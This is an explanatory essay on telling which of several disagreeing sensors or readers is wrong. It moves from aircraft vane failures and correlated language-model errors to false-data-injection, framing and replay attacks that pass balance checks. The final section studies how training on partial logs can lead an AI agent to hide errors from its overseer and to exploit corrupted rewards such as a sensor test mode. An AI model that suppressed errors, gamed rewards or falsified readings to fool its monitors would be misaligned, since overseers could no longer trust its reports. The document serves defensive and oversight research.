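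A history is more useful if it shows when the gap began. If the two sets of figures agreed until Tuesday and have differed by 10 since, somebody can look up whether a technician recalibrated the transmitter that day or whether the agent started running on a new model. If the agent's figures jumped by 10 while the overseer's kept varying around the same level, the agent's side is the first place to look. But if the overseer's figures stopped varying at that moment, the flow may really have risen and the dial may have stuck.

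### Three readers and no known truth

With a third reader, we can estimate all the random errors from the differences alone. Laboratories do this with atomic clocks, for which they often have no better clock as a reference, and call the method the three-cornered hat. The true value drops out when we subtract one reading from another. If the errors are independent, the variance of the difference is therefore the sum of the two error variances. Three readers form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknowns. For reader 1 the solution is

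error variance of reader 1 = ½ (V₁₂ + V₁₃ − V₂₃)

where V₁₂ is the variance of the difference between readers 1 and 2, and so on. If V₁₂ is 5, V₁₃ is 10 and V₂₃ is 13, reader 1 has an error variance of ½ (5 + 10 − 13) = 1. The same calculation gives 4 for reader 2 and 9 for reader 3.

Constant biases still don't affect these variances. The average differences may show that reader 3 is always 10 below the other two, which suggests that reader 3 is the biased one. But this assumes that readers 1 and 2 don't have the same bias.

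Many readings are answers to a yes-or-no question, such as whether an X-ray shows a spot, rather than numbers. The standard model for these comes from a 1979 paper by Philip Dawid and Allan Skene. It assumes that nobody knows which images have a spot, and that each reader has two error rates, one for missing real spots and one for reporting spots that aren't there. A program first takes the majority's answer on each image as the truth and calculates each reader's error rates against it. It then uses these rates to recalculate the probability of a spot on each image, giving more weight to the more reliable readers, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

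The outcome can differ from a majority vote. Suppose half of all images have a spot, one reader is right 95% of the time, and two others are each right 60% of the time. If the first reader reports a spot and the other two don't, the first report gives odds of 19 to 1 in favour of a spot, and the other two together give odds of 2.25 to 1 against. The probability of a spot is then 89%, although most of the readers reported none.

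This model also needs at least three readers. Two readers can answer in four combinations, which give three independent proportions, but there are five unknowns: the share of images with a spot and two error rates for each reader. Three readers can answer in eight combinations, which give seven independent proportions for seven unknowns. That is just enough to calculate the unknowns, with no data left to check the model's assumptions.

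The model assumes that readers do better than chance. Without this assumption, we could swap "spot" and "no spot" in the inferred true answers, treat every good reader as a bad one, and fit the data equally well. The model also assumes that each reader's error rates are the same for every image and that readers make mistakes independently among images with the same true answer. These last two assumptions do not fully hold for real images, because everyone is more likely to miss a faint spot.

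### When readers share a fault

A shared fault is one cause that makes several readings wrong in the same way, such as the common calibration source behind the four flow readings in the Louisiana acid plant. Suppose that readers 1, 2 and 3 really do have error variances of 1, 4 and 9, but that readers 1 and 2 have part of their errors in common, with a covariance of c. The common part cancels when we subtract one from the other, so V₁₂ is 5 − 2c instead of 5. The other two variances stay the same. The formula then gives

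1 − c for reader 1,  4 − c for reader 2,  9 + c for reader 3

Readers 1 and 2 appear more accurate than they are, and the independent reader appears less accurate. If c is greater than 1, the estimate for reader 1 is negative, which shows that an assumption has failed. But if c is 0.5, the estimates are 0.5, 3.5 and 9.5, which all look plausible.

The effect can be large. Suppose three readers are equally good, each with an error variance of 4, but the errors of two of them have a covariance of 3. The three-cornered hat then gives variances of 1 and 1 for those two and 7 for the independent reader. Weighting the readers by the inverse of these estimates would give the independent one a fifteenth of the total weight, when it should have nearly half. The weighted average would have an error variance of 3.1, which is worse than the 2.0 from weighting all three equally.

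A fourth reader helps only in part. If all four readers were independent, V₁₂ + V₃₄ would equal V₁₃ + V₂₄. If readers 1 and 2 share an error, the first sum is too small, but it would also be too small if readers 3 and 4 shared one. Given suitable error variances for the readers, either pattern can produce the same six variances, so again we can detect a shared error but can't tell which pair shares it.

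Majority votes have the same weakness. If three readers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. A reader who disagrees with the other two is right only 10% of the time, so it makes sense to overrule that reader. But if the other two always make the same mistakes, the majority is right just 90% of the time, and the dissenter is right in half of the disagreements.

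### Two frozen sensors and a sound one

Aircraft have provided some serious examples. An airliner's angle of attack is the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, and if this becomes too large, the wings stall and lose lift. Airbus's A320 family measures it with three small vanes near the nose that turn with the airflow. *Measuring the Angle of Attack* (Raab and Fezans, 2024) explains that aircraft usually find a faulty sensor by voting, so if one sensor differs from the other two, the system treats it as faulty. This works well when one sensor fails, but not when two fail together.

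On 27 November 2008, an A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, during a check flight at the end of its lease, killing all seven people on board. BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, a summary by the French accident investigators, states that sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving in level flight and stayed in the same position until the end of the flight. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the full investigation, this happened because workers had rinsed the aircraft three days before the crash without masking the sensors properly, and water got inside and froze at altitude.

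The sensors stopped at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, according to extracts from the BEA's report in *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (Albright, 2016). These were normal values for cruising, and the monitoring system gave no warning. About forty minutes later, the crew deliberately slowed the aircraft to check that its automatic protections would prevent a stall. The blocked sensors kept the protections from activating. Sensor 3 was still working and set off the stall warning at 99 knots. The captain reacted, but the aircraft had meanwhile trimmed itself fully nose-up. Nobody corrected this, and the crew lost control.

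The BEA's findings, as Albright quotes them, attribute the loss of the protections to the nearly simultaneous blockage of two of the three sensors at almost the same angle, and don't describe a vote against sensor 3. The aircraft had one check that didn't depend on comparing vanes. One computer calculated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another from the take-off weight and the fuel burned. When the results diverged, a message to check the weight appeared, but the crew didn't notice it.

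Two faulty sensors outvoted a good one on an A321 that left Bilbao with 109 people on board in November 2014. BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), by Germany's accident investigators, explains that the flight computers compare each sensor with the mean of all three and reject any that is too far from it. If two sensors are stuck at 4.5 degrees and the third correctly shows 1.5, the mean is 3.5, which is 1 degree from the stuck sensors and 2 degrees from the correct one. When two sensors agree, the third is always twice as far from the mean as they are, so it reaches the limit first.

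In the Bilbao case, the computers were already using only sensors 1 and 2 for their calculations, as they normally do. Both had frozen at around 4.5 degrees during the climb. Stall protection intervenes at a limit that falls as an aircraft gets faster, and that limit had dropped to 4.2 degrees by the time the co-pilot switched off the autopilot. The computers reacted as if a stall were near and pushed the nose down until the aircraft was descending at 4,000 feet a minute. About a minute after the autopilot was switched off, the computers rejected sensor 3, the only one working.

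The commander stopped the descent, but had to keep pulling back on the stick to stay level. Meanwhile, a failure message appeared for sensor 3. Technicians on the ground suggested checking the three values and, if necessary, switching off the unit that processed sensor 3's data. The crew switched it off, which changed nothing, and then turned it back on. The technicians did not suggest that sensors 1 and 2 might have frozen until they had reviewed the values. The crew switched off the unit for sensor 2, and the aircraft flew normally again, 54 minutes after the computers had rejected sensor 3, which was working correctly.

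Airbus responded by telling crews to switch off two of the three units in such a situation, which disables the protection. According to the US Department of Transportation, a rule also requires new flight-control software across the A320 family that is better at detecting blocked sensors, including several blocked at once.

Adding a fourth vane of the same design would not help much if the same water could freeze it. Raab and Fezans instead compare the vanes with estimates from other physical quantities:

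- The inertial system, which senses acceleration and rotation without any contact with the air, gives the direction in which the aircraft is moving relative to its nose. Without wind, this angle should equal the angle of attack.
- The angle of attack can also be worked out from the lift, using the aircraft's mass, acceleration and airspeed and a model of its aerodynamics. They fitted the model to more than 360 test manoeuvres.
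- The rate at which the angle changes should match the aircraft's measured rotation and acceleration. A frozen vane shows no change even when the nose is rising.

These checks have their own errors. Wind makes the inertial estimate differ from the reading of a working vane, and the lift estimate depends on the accuracy of the aerodynamic model. The angle also depends on where it is measured. In one test with rapid pitching, the angle at the vane differed by up to about a degree from the angle at the accelerometers near the aircraft's centre. A threshold tight enough to catch every frozen vane might therefore also cause false alarms in rough flying. But ice in a vane doesn't affect a gyroscope, so their errors are unlikely to have the same cause.

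Raab and Fezans also point out that a stuck sensor can go unnoticed for a long time in steady cruise, because the correct value hardly changes. The same is true of the feed pipe, where a dial stuck at 90 will match every other instrument for as long as the flow is 90. Weeks of agreement at a constant flow are therefore little evidence that the dial works. Increasing the flow by a few tonnes and watching the needle would be a better test.

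### Language models that make the same mistakes

When an agent and its overseer disagree, asking another AI model is quick and inexpensive, but the usefulness of its answer depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 71 models and the other with 349. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly, because two good models will agree on most of the questions they get right.

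On the first leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On the second, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but models from different companies could share them too. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after allowing for company and, where known, size and architecture. So replacing a weak second reader with a stronger one may make the second reading less independent.

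The pattern persists in newer work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and reports that those which failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made their errors independently, a majority vote would be right on about 98% of yes-or-no questions. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, but a vote couldn't show which one.

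Some of this agreement may not come from flaws in the models. An exam question may have one tempting wrong option that many people would also choose. Some answer keys may also be wrong, in which case good models will agree on the right answer and the benchmark will count them all as mistaken. Models may also share fewer errors when they read gauges or logs than when they answer exam questions. Still, these results make it a poor default to assume that models err independently.

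Shared errors also distort scores when one model judges another. Kim and colleagues scored models using other models' answers as the answer key, then compared these scores with the true ones. The judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. They underrated more accurate models, because they marked right answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves. This is the discrete version of what happens to reader 3 in the three-cornered hat.

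Suppose again that the agent reads a gauge correctly 93% of the time and the overseer 97% of the time. By a rough calculation, the agent is right in about 28% of their disagreements. Now a second model, also right 93% of the time overall, gives the same reading as the agent. If its errors are independent of the agent's, and two wrong readings match a third of the time, the probability that the agent is right rises to 94%. But if the second model fails on half of the readings that the agent gets wrong, and then gives the same wrong value 60% of the time, as on the first leaderboard, the probability rises only to 56%. The "half" is invented, but the result depends heavily on how often the models fail together, which the overseer can't learn from the disputed readings.

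One way to obtain it is to test the readers on cases with known answers, which Kim and colleagues recommend doing for each combination of judge and model. The same tests would show how often the overseer and the agent err on the same cases, if the overseer writes down a reading before seeing the agent's, since people often adopt an AI's answer. A known value can also show which reader has a constant bias, which a history of paired readings cannot. At the plant, the operators could collect what the feed pipe delivers in ten minutes and weigh it on a scale that shares no parts with the transmitter or the dial.

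## When an outsider falsifies the sensors

The tests for gross errors work because accidental errors rarely fit a plant's balances, but an intruder can choose errors that do. Suppose the unaltered readings would be 90 on both feed instruments and 50 and 41 on the product meters. An intruder on the plant's data link adds 10 to the transmitter's reading and 10 to the first product meter's. The control room then receives 100, 60 and 41, while the dial on the pipe still shows 90. These are the same figures that earlier led us to blame the dial, but this time the overseer is right and the agent has correctly read falsified data.

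The conclusion that the dial is wrong depends on the product meters being accurate. It also relied on the argument that two particular instruments seldom fail together. That argument no longer holds, because an intruder with access to the data link can probably change two readings about as easily as one.

### Why the residuals stay the same

The problem is a general one, as Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) showed in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*. Grid control centres test their meters in much the same way as the plant does. Let a be the list of amounts that the falsifier adds to the measurements y, and suppose that a itself obeys the balances, so that Ca = 0. In the notation used for reconciliation, the proof takes two lines:

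C(y + a) − d = Cy − d

(y + a) − ΣCᵀ(CΣCᵀ)⁻¹(Cy − d) = x̂ + a

All three tests for gross errors use only the imbalances, which the falsification leaves unchanged (first line). The reconciled values move by the full amount of the falsification (second line). The measurements move by the same amount, so every residual stays the same.

If we leave out the dial, C at the plant is (1, −1, −1) and a is (10, 10, 0), so Ca is 10 − 10 = 0. The unaltered and falsified readings therefore both give a χ² of 0.17. Neither a stricter threshold nor a robust estimator would help, because the three readings are consistent with one another.

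In a large network, an outsider may need to falsify only a small share of the meters. Liu and colleagues simulated a standard test grid with 300 buses (the points where power lines meet) and 1,122 meters. In most cases, falsifying 10 meters was enough to put a chosen error into one of the estimated values.

The falsifier also has to know how the network is connected. In a longer version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) point out that the connections change often because of maintenance and outages, and that usually only the control centre has the current layout. Many meters are in guarded substations, and experienced operators may notice something odd. The proof uses a simplified, linear model of the grid.

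*Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) later removed that last limitation by using the full nonlinear equations on a simulated 14-bus grid. The average χ² was 43.6 for both unaltered and falsified data, although the falsification had moved one estimated voltage angle by 4 degrees. That result was for an outsider who knew the grid exactly. An outsider who knew only part of it was the easiest of all to catch, because the false values were large and inconsistent with each other.

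### How an honest meter takes the blame

The intruder at the plant didn't hide the falsification completely, because the global test still raised an alarm when the dial was included. To raise the feed by 10 without triggering the alarm, the intruder would have had to change the dial as well. But the alarm didn't stop the attack, since the test then removed the dial and accepted the false readings.

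*Data Framing Attack on State Estimation* (Kim, Tong and Thomas, 2013) describes framing, in which the falsifier lets the alarm go off but makes a working meter look faulty. The paper shows that, under certain conditions, framing takes only half as many meters as a falsification that raises no alarm, and can still move the estimate by any amount. It may also be harder to uncover, because operators who think they have found the faulty meter have little reason to keep looking.

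### How many false sensors a system can tolerate

Suppose four sensors measure the same thing, and two report 100 while the other two report 90. If two of them may be corrupted, either pair could be correct, and the data would be identical in both cases. No calculation from these data can show which pair is correct, so the true value can't be reliably recovered once as many as half the sensors may be corrupted.

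In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) show that the true state can be recovered despite any q corrupted sensors if and only if any two different states would produce different readings at more than 2q sensors. If two states differ at only 2q sensors, a falsifier can make q of those sensors match the wrong state. The other q still match the right one, so either state could explain the readings with q corrupted sensors.

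With p sensors, therefore, no method can tolerate p/2 or more corrupted ones. The most it can tolerate is one out of three or four, or two out of five or six. Some systems tolerate fewer. A change in the plant's feed would change the readings of both feed instruments and at least one product meter. Because it may affect only those three sensors, the feed can be recovered if one is corrupted but not if two are. Moving 10 tonnes from one product to the other would change only the readings of the two product meters, so a single corrupted product meter can leave the split between the products unknown.

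Readings taken over time can help. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all linear systems can tolerate the maximum number of falsified sensors if the readings cover as many time steps as there are unknown state variables. Their analysis leaves out random error and assumes that the falsifier controls the same sensors throughout. Under these assumptions, the best possible method is to look for the smallest set of falsified sensors that would explain all the readings.

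At the plant, this method would blame the dial, because the alternative requires two corrupted instruments. That would be correct if at most one were corrupted, but here two are. Somebody has to decide in advance how many sensors an intruder could corrupt, based on how the intruder could reach them. If all the electronic meters send their data through one computer, an intruder who controls that computer can falsify all their readings, however many meters there are.

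### What detectors catch

Checks against physical laws catch crude falsifications well. On the 14-bus grid, Hoque and colleagues' residual check flagged 99% of snapshots with a crude false value, but only 7% of those whose false values obeyed the equations. It also flagged about 6% of unfalsified snapshots, so the 7% is hardly better than chance.

False data can obey the equations and still be unusual for a particular system. The loads on a grid, for example, tend to rise and fall in familiar patterns. Hoque and colleagues tested one detector that learns which combinations of values are normal and another that forecasts each value from its recent trend. Both caught sudden changes, but the second can miss a slow enough drift because the drift becomes part of the trend it uses to forecast. The table gives the share of drifts each detector caught when both were set to raise false alarms about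 5% of the time.

| Drift per time step | Forecasts, 14 buses | Normal patterns, 14 buses | Forecasts, 118 buses | Normal patterns, 118 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05° | 60% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.02° | 10% | 100% | 14% | 48% |

These results come from simulations and may not carry over to a real plant. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, applied the same kinds of falsification to data from a simulated chemical plant and from a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium. He set 11 detectors to a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or about three false alarms a day. The best neural network flagged every reading affected by a slow sensor drift on the simulator, but 10% of them on the real loop. Older statistical methods did better, and the best flagged every affected reading on the real loop for seven of the nine falsifications. However, none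 of the falsifications was designed to evade a particular detector.

Many real systems also lack sensors in some places. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) cites an audit of SWaT, a water-treatment plant built for security research. Checks based on flow and mass balances flagged only 13 to 16 of 36 physical attacks, partly because some stages had no meters.

An AI agent that acts on sensor data needs checks of this kind too. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) studied language-model agents that decide when an engine needs maintenance, based on a prediction of its remaining life. A monitor outside the agent checks that remaining life never goes up and never falls by more than one cycle for each cycle of use. This cut the share of healthy-engine cases that a hidden attacker could affect from 52.9% to 4.6%, while sending 2.7% of untampered cases to a person.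 By contrast, an attacker who knew the defences got past a standard outlier detector in about half of cases. The scheme assumes that the attacker can't alter the monitor itself.

Language models can also write such checks. In *PIA* (2026), Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour had an agent write balance equations for tanks and rules for pumps and controllers. Agents that worked only from the plant's description lost up to 0.28 in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. Testing each rule against normal data prevented this loss.

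### Signed readings and protected meters

A sensor can attach a cryptographic signature to each reading so the receiver can tell whether anyone changed it in transit. If the signed message includes the time, the receiver can also reject old readings. Fawzi and colleagues note that a false reading can come from the sensor or from its communication link. A signature can't reveal that the sensor itself produced a false reading, and it protects the link only while the key stays secret.

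Signatures would have stopped an intruder at the plant who had access only to the data link. They would not have helped the container ship MSC Antonia, because the counterfeit GPS signal entered through the antenna and the receiver would have signed a false position.

Genuine sensor data can also mislead an AI. *SHM*, a paper from the French research institute CEA-List, describes an experiment in which a neural network used sensors on a metal plate to look for defects. The researchers had tampered with the network's training so that it would misjudge a real defect when an object was placed on the plate. This worked in more than 80% of physical trials, and the network otherwise behaved normally. Signatures on the sensor data would not have revealed the tampering, because every sensor reported what it measured.

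Another defence is to put some meters out of an intruder's reach, with locked cabinets and separate cables. Kim, Tong and Thomas cite a theorem that helps choose which ones. It states that a falsification can leave every residual unchanged only if the meters beyond the falsifier's control can't determine the whole state. At the plant, protecting the two product meters is therefore enough, because they determine all the flows. If only the two feed instruments were protected, an intruder could still shift reported tonnes from one product to the other. On a larger system, such as Hoque and colleagues' 118-bus grid with 700 measurements and 235 unknowns, full protection would need at least 235 secure measurements.

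Even then, the test must account for which meters are protected. Suppose the intruder raises both feed readings to 100 while the protected product meters correctly show 50 and 41. The balances conflict, which triggers an alarm. But z is 4.5 for each product meter and only 2.6 for each feed instrument, and removing either product meter makes the other three readings agree perfectly. An ordinary test would therefore discard an accurate, protected meter. Operators can forbid the test from discarding protected meters, but if one ever breaks, the program will attribute the error to the others.

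### A secret signal against replayed data

In a replay, the falsifier shows a recording of normal operation in place of live data. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, did this at an Iranian enrichment plant while it damaged the centrifuges. Replayed readings satisfy every balance and normal pattern because they are real readings from an earlier time. In Blakely's tests, none of the detector families caught any replayed readings, on either the simulator or the real loop.

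Network traffic may still reveal a replay. Hoque and colleagues tested a detector on real traffic from grid control equipment, using the type and timing of messages but not the values in them. It flagged 87% of the periods with replayed messages, but only 11% of those in which someone had changed a value. Sandia National Laboratories' *Protecting the grid with artificial intelligence* describes a detector that analyzes both kinds of data together.

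Watermarking is a way to check whether sensor readings are live. The controller adds small random changes to its commands and keeps them secret. If the readings are a recording, they will contain the response to older changes instead of the current ones.

At the plant, the controller could vary the feed valve at random, with a standard deviation of 1 tonne an hour. On average, each tonne added at the valve should appear as a tonne at the transmitter if the data are live, but not if they are a recording. If the flow is otherwise steady and the transmitter has its usual scatter of 2, about 45 readings would separate the two cases by three standard errors. With changes half as large, it would take about 150. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) describes how a stronger signal makes a replay easier to detect but makes control worse. For linear systems,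 engineers can calculate both effects exactly, according to *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026).

This simple check wouldn't catch an intruder who took the live reading and added 10, because the altered reading would still show the response. A good model of how the system changes over time allows more thorough tests. *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) proves that, under suitable conditions, any distortion that goes undetected must have an average power of zero, even if all the sensors are malicious and work together. This limits lasting falsification but doesn't rule out brief falsification.

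Watermarking can also work with camera images. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a robot arm that reaches for a target while avoiding a person's moving arm. A neural network predicts how the camera's view should change after each command, including its secret signal. If the images keep failing to match the predictions, a separate controller stops the robot. This assumes that the attacker can't observe the secret signal and that the robot's measurements of its own position and speed are genuine.

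A related method is to change the system itself without warning. Kim, Tong and Thomas mention a proposal to deliberately alter a power line's electrical properties and check whether the meters respond as they should. A falsifier who didn't expect the change would keep supplying data that fit the old network.

### Inspecting an operator who might cheat

Nuclear inspectors have long assumed that the person supplying the data may be lying. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. A facility's operator reports how much material was there at the start, came in, went out and is left. If the figures don't balance, some material is unaccounted for. But an operator who has removed plutonium can report figures that balance, just as the intruder did with the flow meters. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic*, from Los Alamos National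 Laboratory, explains that inspectors therefore remeasure a sample of the items.

Burr et al. (2016) describe two ways to compare the results. One is to check each sampled item separately, and raise an alarm if the operator's and inspector's values differ by more than about three standard deviations. The other is the operator-inspector difference statistic, D, which estimates the total overstatement across all the items:

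D = N × the average of (operator's value − inspector's value)

N is the number of items in the store, and the average covers the n items that the inspector measured. When the errors don't depend on the size of the item, D has a variance of

N² (σ_R²/n + σ_S²)

where σ_R is the random error in each difference, and σ_S is the systematic error that all the differences share. A larger sample reduces only the first part.

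Suppose a store has 200 containers, each declared to hold 1 kilogram of plutonium, and the inspector measures 50 of them. Let σ_R be 50 grams and σ_S be 5 grams. D then has a standard deviation of 1.7 kilograms, so the alarm goes off at 5.2 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity. The table shows roughly how likely each test is to detect a loss of that size.

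| Where the 8 kg is missing from | Item-by-item test | D test |
|---|---|---|
| 40 g from every container | 50% | 95% |
| All the material from eight containers | 90% | 70% |

When the loss is spread out, no single container looks very wrong, but the differences add up. When eight containers are empty, the inspector only has to pick one of them to find the loss. The D test is weaker here because its result depends heavily on how many of the eight are in the sample. Krieger, Bevill and colleagues (2023) note in *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests and the D statistic* that the IAEA's sampling plans assume the item-by-item test alone, and they analyse what happens when inspectors use both.

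Burr et al. point out that the inspector's instruments are usually less accurate than the operator's, but they are useful because the operator doesn't control them and can't predict which containers the inspector will choose. If the two sets of measurements agree, the agency uses the operator's figures for the balance. If they differ by too much, it investigates the cause, which may be innocent. The agency also relies on containment and surveillance, such as seals and cameras, which Nuclear Engineering International describes as important complements to the measurements.

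An overseer at the plant could do something similar, and the method would work whether the falsifier was an intruder or the agent itself. After the agent has reported the day's hourly figures for the feed, the overseer could compare some of them with readings from a portable meter that keeps its own log and has no connection to the plant's network. If someone had falsified the readings for six of the 24 hours by 10 tonnes and the overseer checked six hours at random, the chance of missing all the false readings would be about 14%. With 12 checks, it would be less than 1%.

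## Why an AI might alter or withhold what its overseer sees

An intruder who falsifies a flow reading usually has a reason to harm the plant. The plant's own AI agent may have no such reason, but its training can still give it an incentive to falsify readings. In reinforcement learning, an AI attempts a task many times and gets a score, called a reward, for each attempt. The training program then adjusts the AI to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the reward depends on what a person sees or a sensor records, the AI can raise it by doing the task better or by changing what is seen or recorded.

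### Scoring an agent on a partial view

Developers often get rewards from people, who compare two attempts and choose the better one. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what happens when these evaluators see only part of each attempt, such as a log. In their model, an evaluator infers from the log what probably happened and estimates how much that would be worth. The evaluator then prefers log 1 to log 2 with probability

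1 / (1 + exp(−β(V₁ − V₂)))

where V₁ and V₂ are the estimated values and a higher β means more consistent choices. With enough comparisons, the training program can recover these estimates, up to a constant, and it rewards the agent accordingly. Averaged over many attempts, a policy (a way of acting) therefore has

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with the one that is truly best. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better than the best policy and makes the evaluator overestimate its value more. It shows overjustification if it makes the evaluator underestimate its value less but is truly worse than the best policy. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

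They prove that if the same events always produce the same log, and training prefers a worse policy to the best one, at least one of these failures must be present. This follows from the equation, because a policy with a lower true value can look better only through more overestimation or less underestimation.

In one example, an agent installs a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can then try to install CUDA, a package for computing on graphics cards. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, in which case a failure subtracts 6 instead. A log that mentions only the driver may mean that the agent stopped there or that it hid a failure. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, and an evaluator who sees such a log thinks a hidden failure is 50% likely, the evaluator would value the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 6) = −2.

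| Policy | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Training favours hiding errors until the evaluator's suspicion reaches five in six, even though logging them is more valuable. In simulated training, the agent's behaviour changed at the point the theory predicted.

More suspicion can cause the opposite problem. Suppose that CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and the evaluator's suspicion is 90%. The best policy is to stop after the driver, which is worth 1 but looks worth −4.4 to the evaluator. Trying CUDA and logging the likely failure is worth −2.5, and the evaluator also values it at −2.5, so training favours that policy. This is overjustification, because the agent attempts a nearly hopeless installation to show that it isn't hiding a failed one.

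An agent can also gain without suppressing anything. In another example, a successful installation of NumPy, a mathematics package, leaves no message. If the evaluator is 90% sure that no message means success, skipping the installation looks worth 5.5. It is actually worth 1, while an attempt that would work half the time is worth 3.

An evaluator who knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would not make these errors on average, but Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic. They also tried correcting for what the evaluator believes on seeing each log. This led to the best policy in three of four test cases, one of them by luck, but not in the 50% example above. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the evaluator's choices reveal only an average value for the two. The training program could wrongly assign a far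 higher value to success with errors suppressed than to success without, and still fit the feedback. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) does not require exact knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs, but its more flexible model must still be able to represent them.

### An AI that shares its overseer's goals

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) considers an assistant that wants exactly what the person wants but may not know all of their preferences. In the paper, an action interferes with observations if another available action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the person more information.

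Such an assistant often has good reason to reveal errors. In one example, an installation works half the time, and the person must decide whether to run an experiment that gains 1 point if it worked and loses 2 if it didn't. Without a log, the person doesn't run the experiment, because doing so would lose half a point on average. With a log, the person runs it only when the installation worked and gains half a point on average, so the best assistant turns logging on.

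However, there are three reasons why a well-meaning assistant might interfere.

| Reason | Example | When the reason disappears |
|---|---|---|
| To pass on what only the assistant knows | It removes software versions that it knows are incompatible from a list | It has no private information, or can explain what it knows at no cost and be understood |
| To learn what the person wants | It makes two similar computers look different to see which kind the person chooses | Both sides can communicate freely, or the person chooses partly to inform the assistant |
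| To make a choice easier | It shows a short summary instead of a full manual | The person always chooses the best option |

The third reason can apply even when neither side has private information. Suppose one of two command options is better than the other by either 1 point or 7, with equal probability. The manual gives the better option and the size of its advantage. The summary gives only the better option, so a person who reads only the summary expects an advantage of 4 points. Assume the person chooses according to the formula above, with β = 1. With the manual, the person picks the better option 73% of the time when it is better by 1 point and almost always when it is better by 7, for an average gain of 3.86 points. With the summary, the person picks the better option 98% of the time, for an average gain of 3.93.

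Interference is therefore not proof of bad intent. At the plant, an agent might remove the dial from the overseer's screen because it knew the dial was stuck or because it wanted to conceal a low flow. If the agent could easily have written "the dial is stuck, so I have hidden it", the first innocent reason is much weaker. It still carries some weight because, as Emmons and colleagues note, messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

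The overseer's knowledge of the agent's policy also matters. An overseer who knows that the agent removes only faulty instruments can infer that a missing instrument is faulty, but one who doesn't know this rule can't. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best joint strategy in which the agent's policy as a whole doesn't interfere with what the overseer observes, even if some of its individual actions do.

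### Rewards that an agent cannot check

Rewards can also be wrong when no person gives them. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, which earned it a high score but lost it every race. The paper calls a reward corrupt when the value the agent observes differs from the true one, whether through a software bug, a sensor fault or tampering.

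In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward for a state (a situation it can be in) only while it is in that state. Suppose the plant's agent gets 1 point whenever the transmitter shows 100 tonnes an hour. In normal operation the flow is 90, so the agent gets 0. It then finds that the transmitter has a test mode that displays 100 whatever the flow, and it gets 1 point in that mode. The true reward is 0 in both states, but the agent can't tell from what it observes that the point for test mode is false. Even if it knew that at most one of the two rewards was corrupt, it could rule out only the case where both are wrong, in which normal operation is worth 1 and test mode 0.

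An agent that tries to pursue the true reward can still do badly. Everitt and colleagues construct cases with any number of states where the observed reward might be corrupt, though it actually is in at most two. With ten such states, an agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence of the true reward can still end up losing 0.9 of a possible 1 point at every step. If corruption can take any form, every learning method has a worst-case loss at least half that of the worst method.

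Learning becomes possible if the agent can find out about a state's reward from other states. Suppose it can learn about both rewards in normal operation and again in test mode. If the two sets of values agree and at most one state is corrupt, they must be right. If they disagree, it needs a third state to settle the matter. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn every true reward in a finite expected time under these conditions:

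- There are finitely many states and actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other in a limited expected time.
- At most q states are corrupt, and none of these belongs to a set of states known to be safe. Whatever the agent observes about rewards from any other state is correct.
- The agent can observe each state's reward from at least one safe state, or from more than 2q states.

The last condition guarantees a trustworthy source or an honest majority, similar to the limit on how many falsified sensors a system can tolerate. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets the conditions only if no reward is corrupt. An AI that infers its goals from a person's actions may also fail to meet them, because those actions mostly reveal the value of states that can be reached soon. Careful human evaluations are more promising if the agent can receive them in a safe state, such as back in the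 laboratory.

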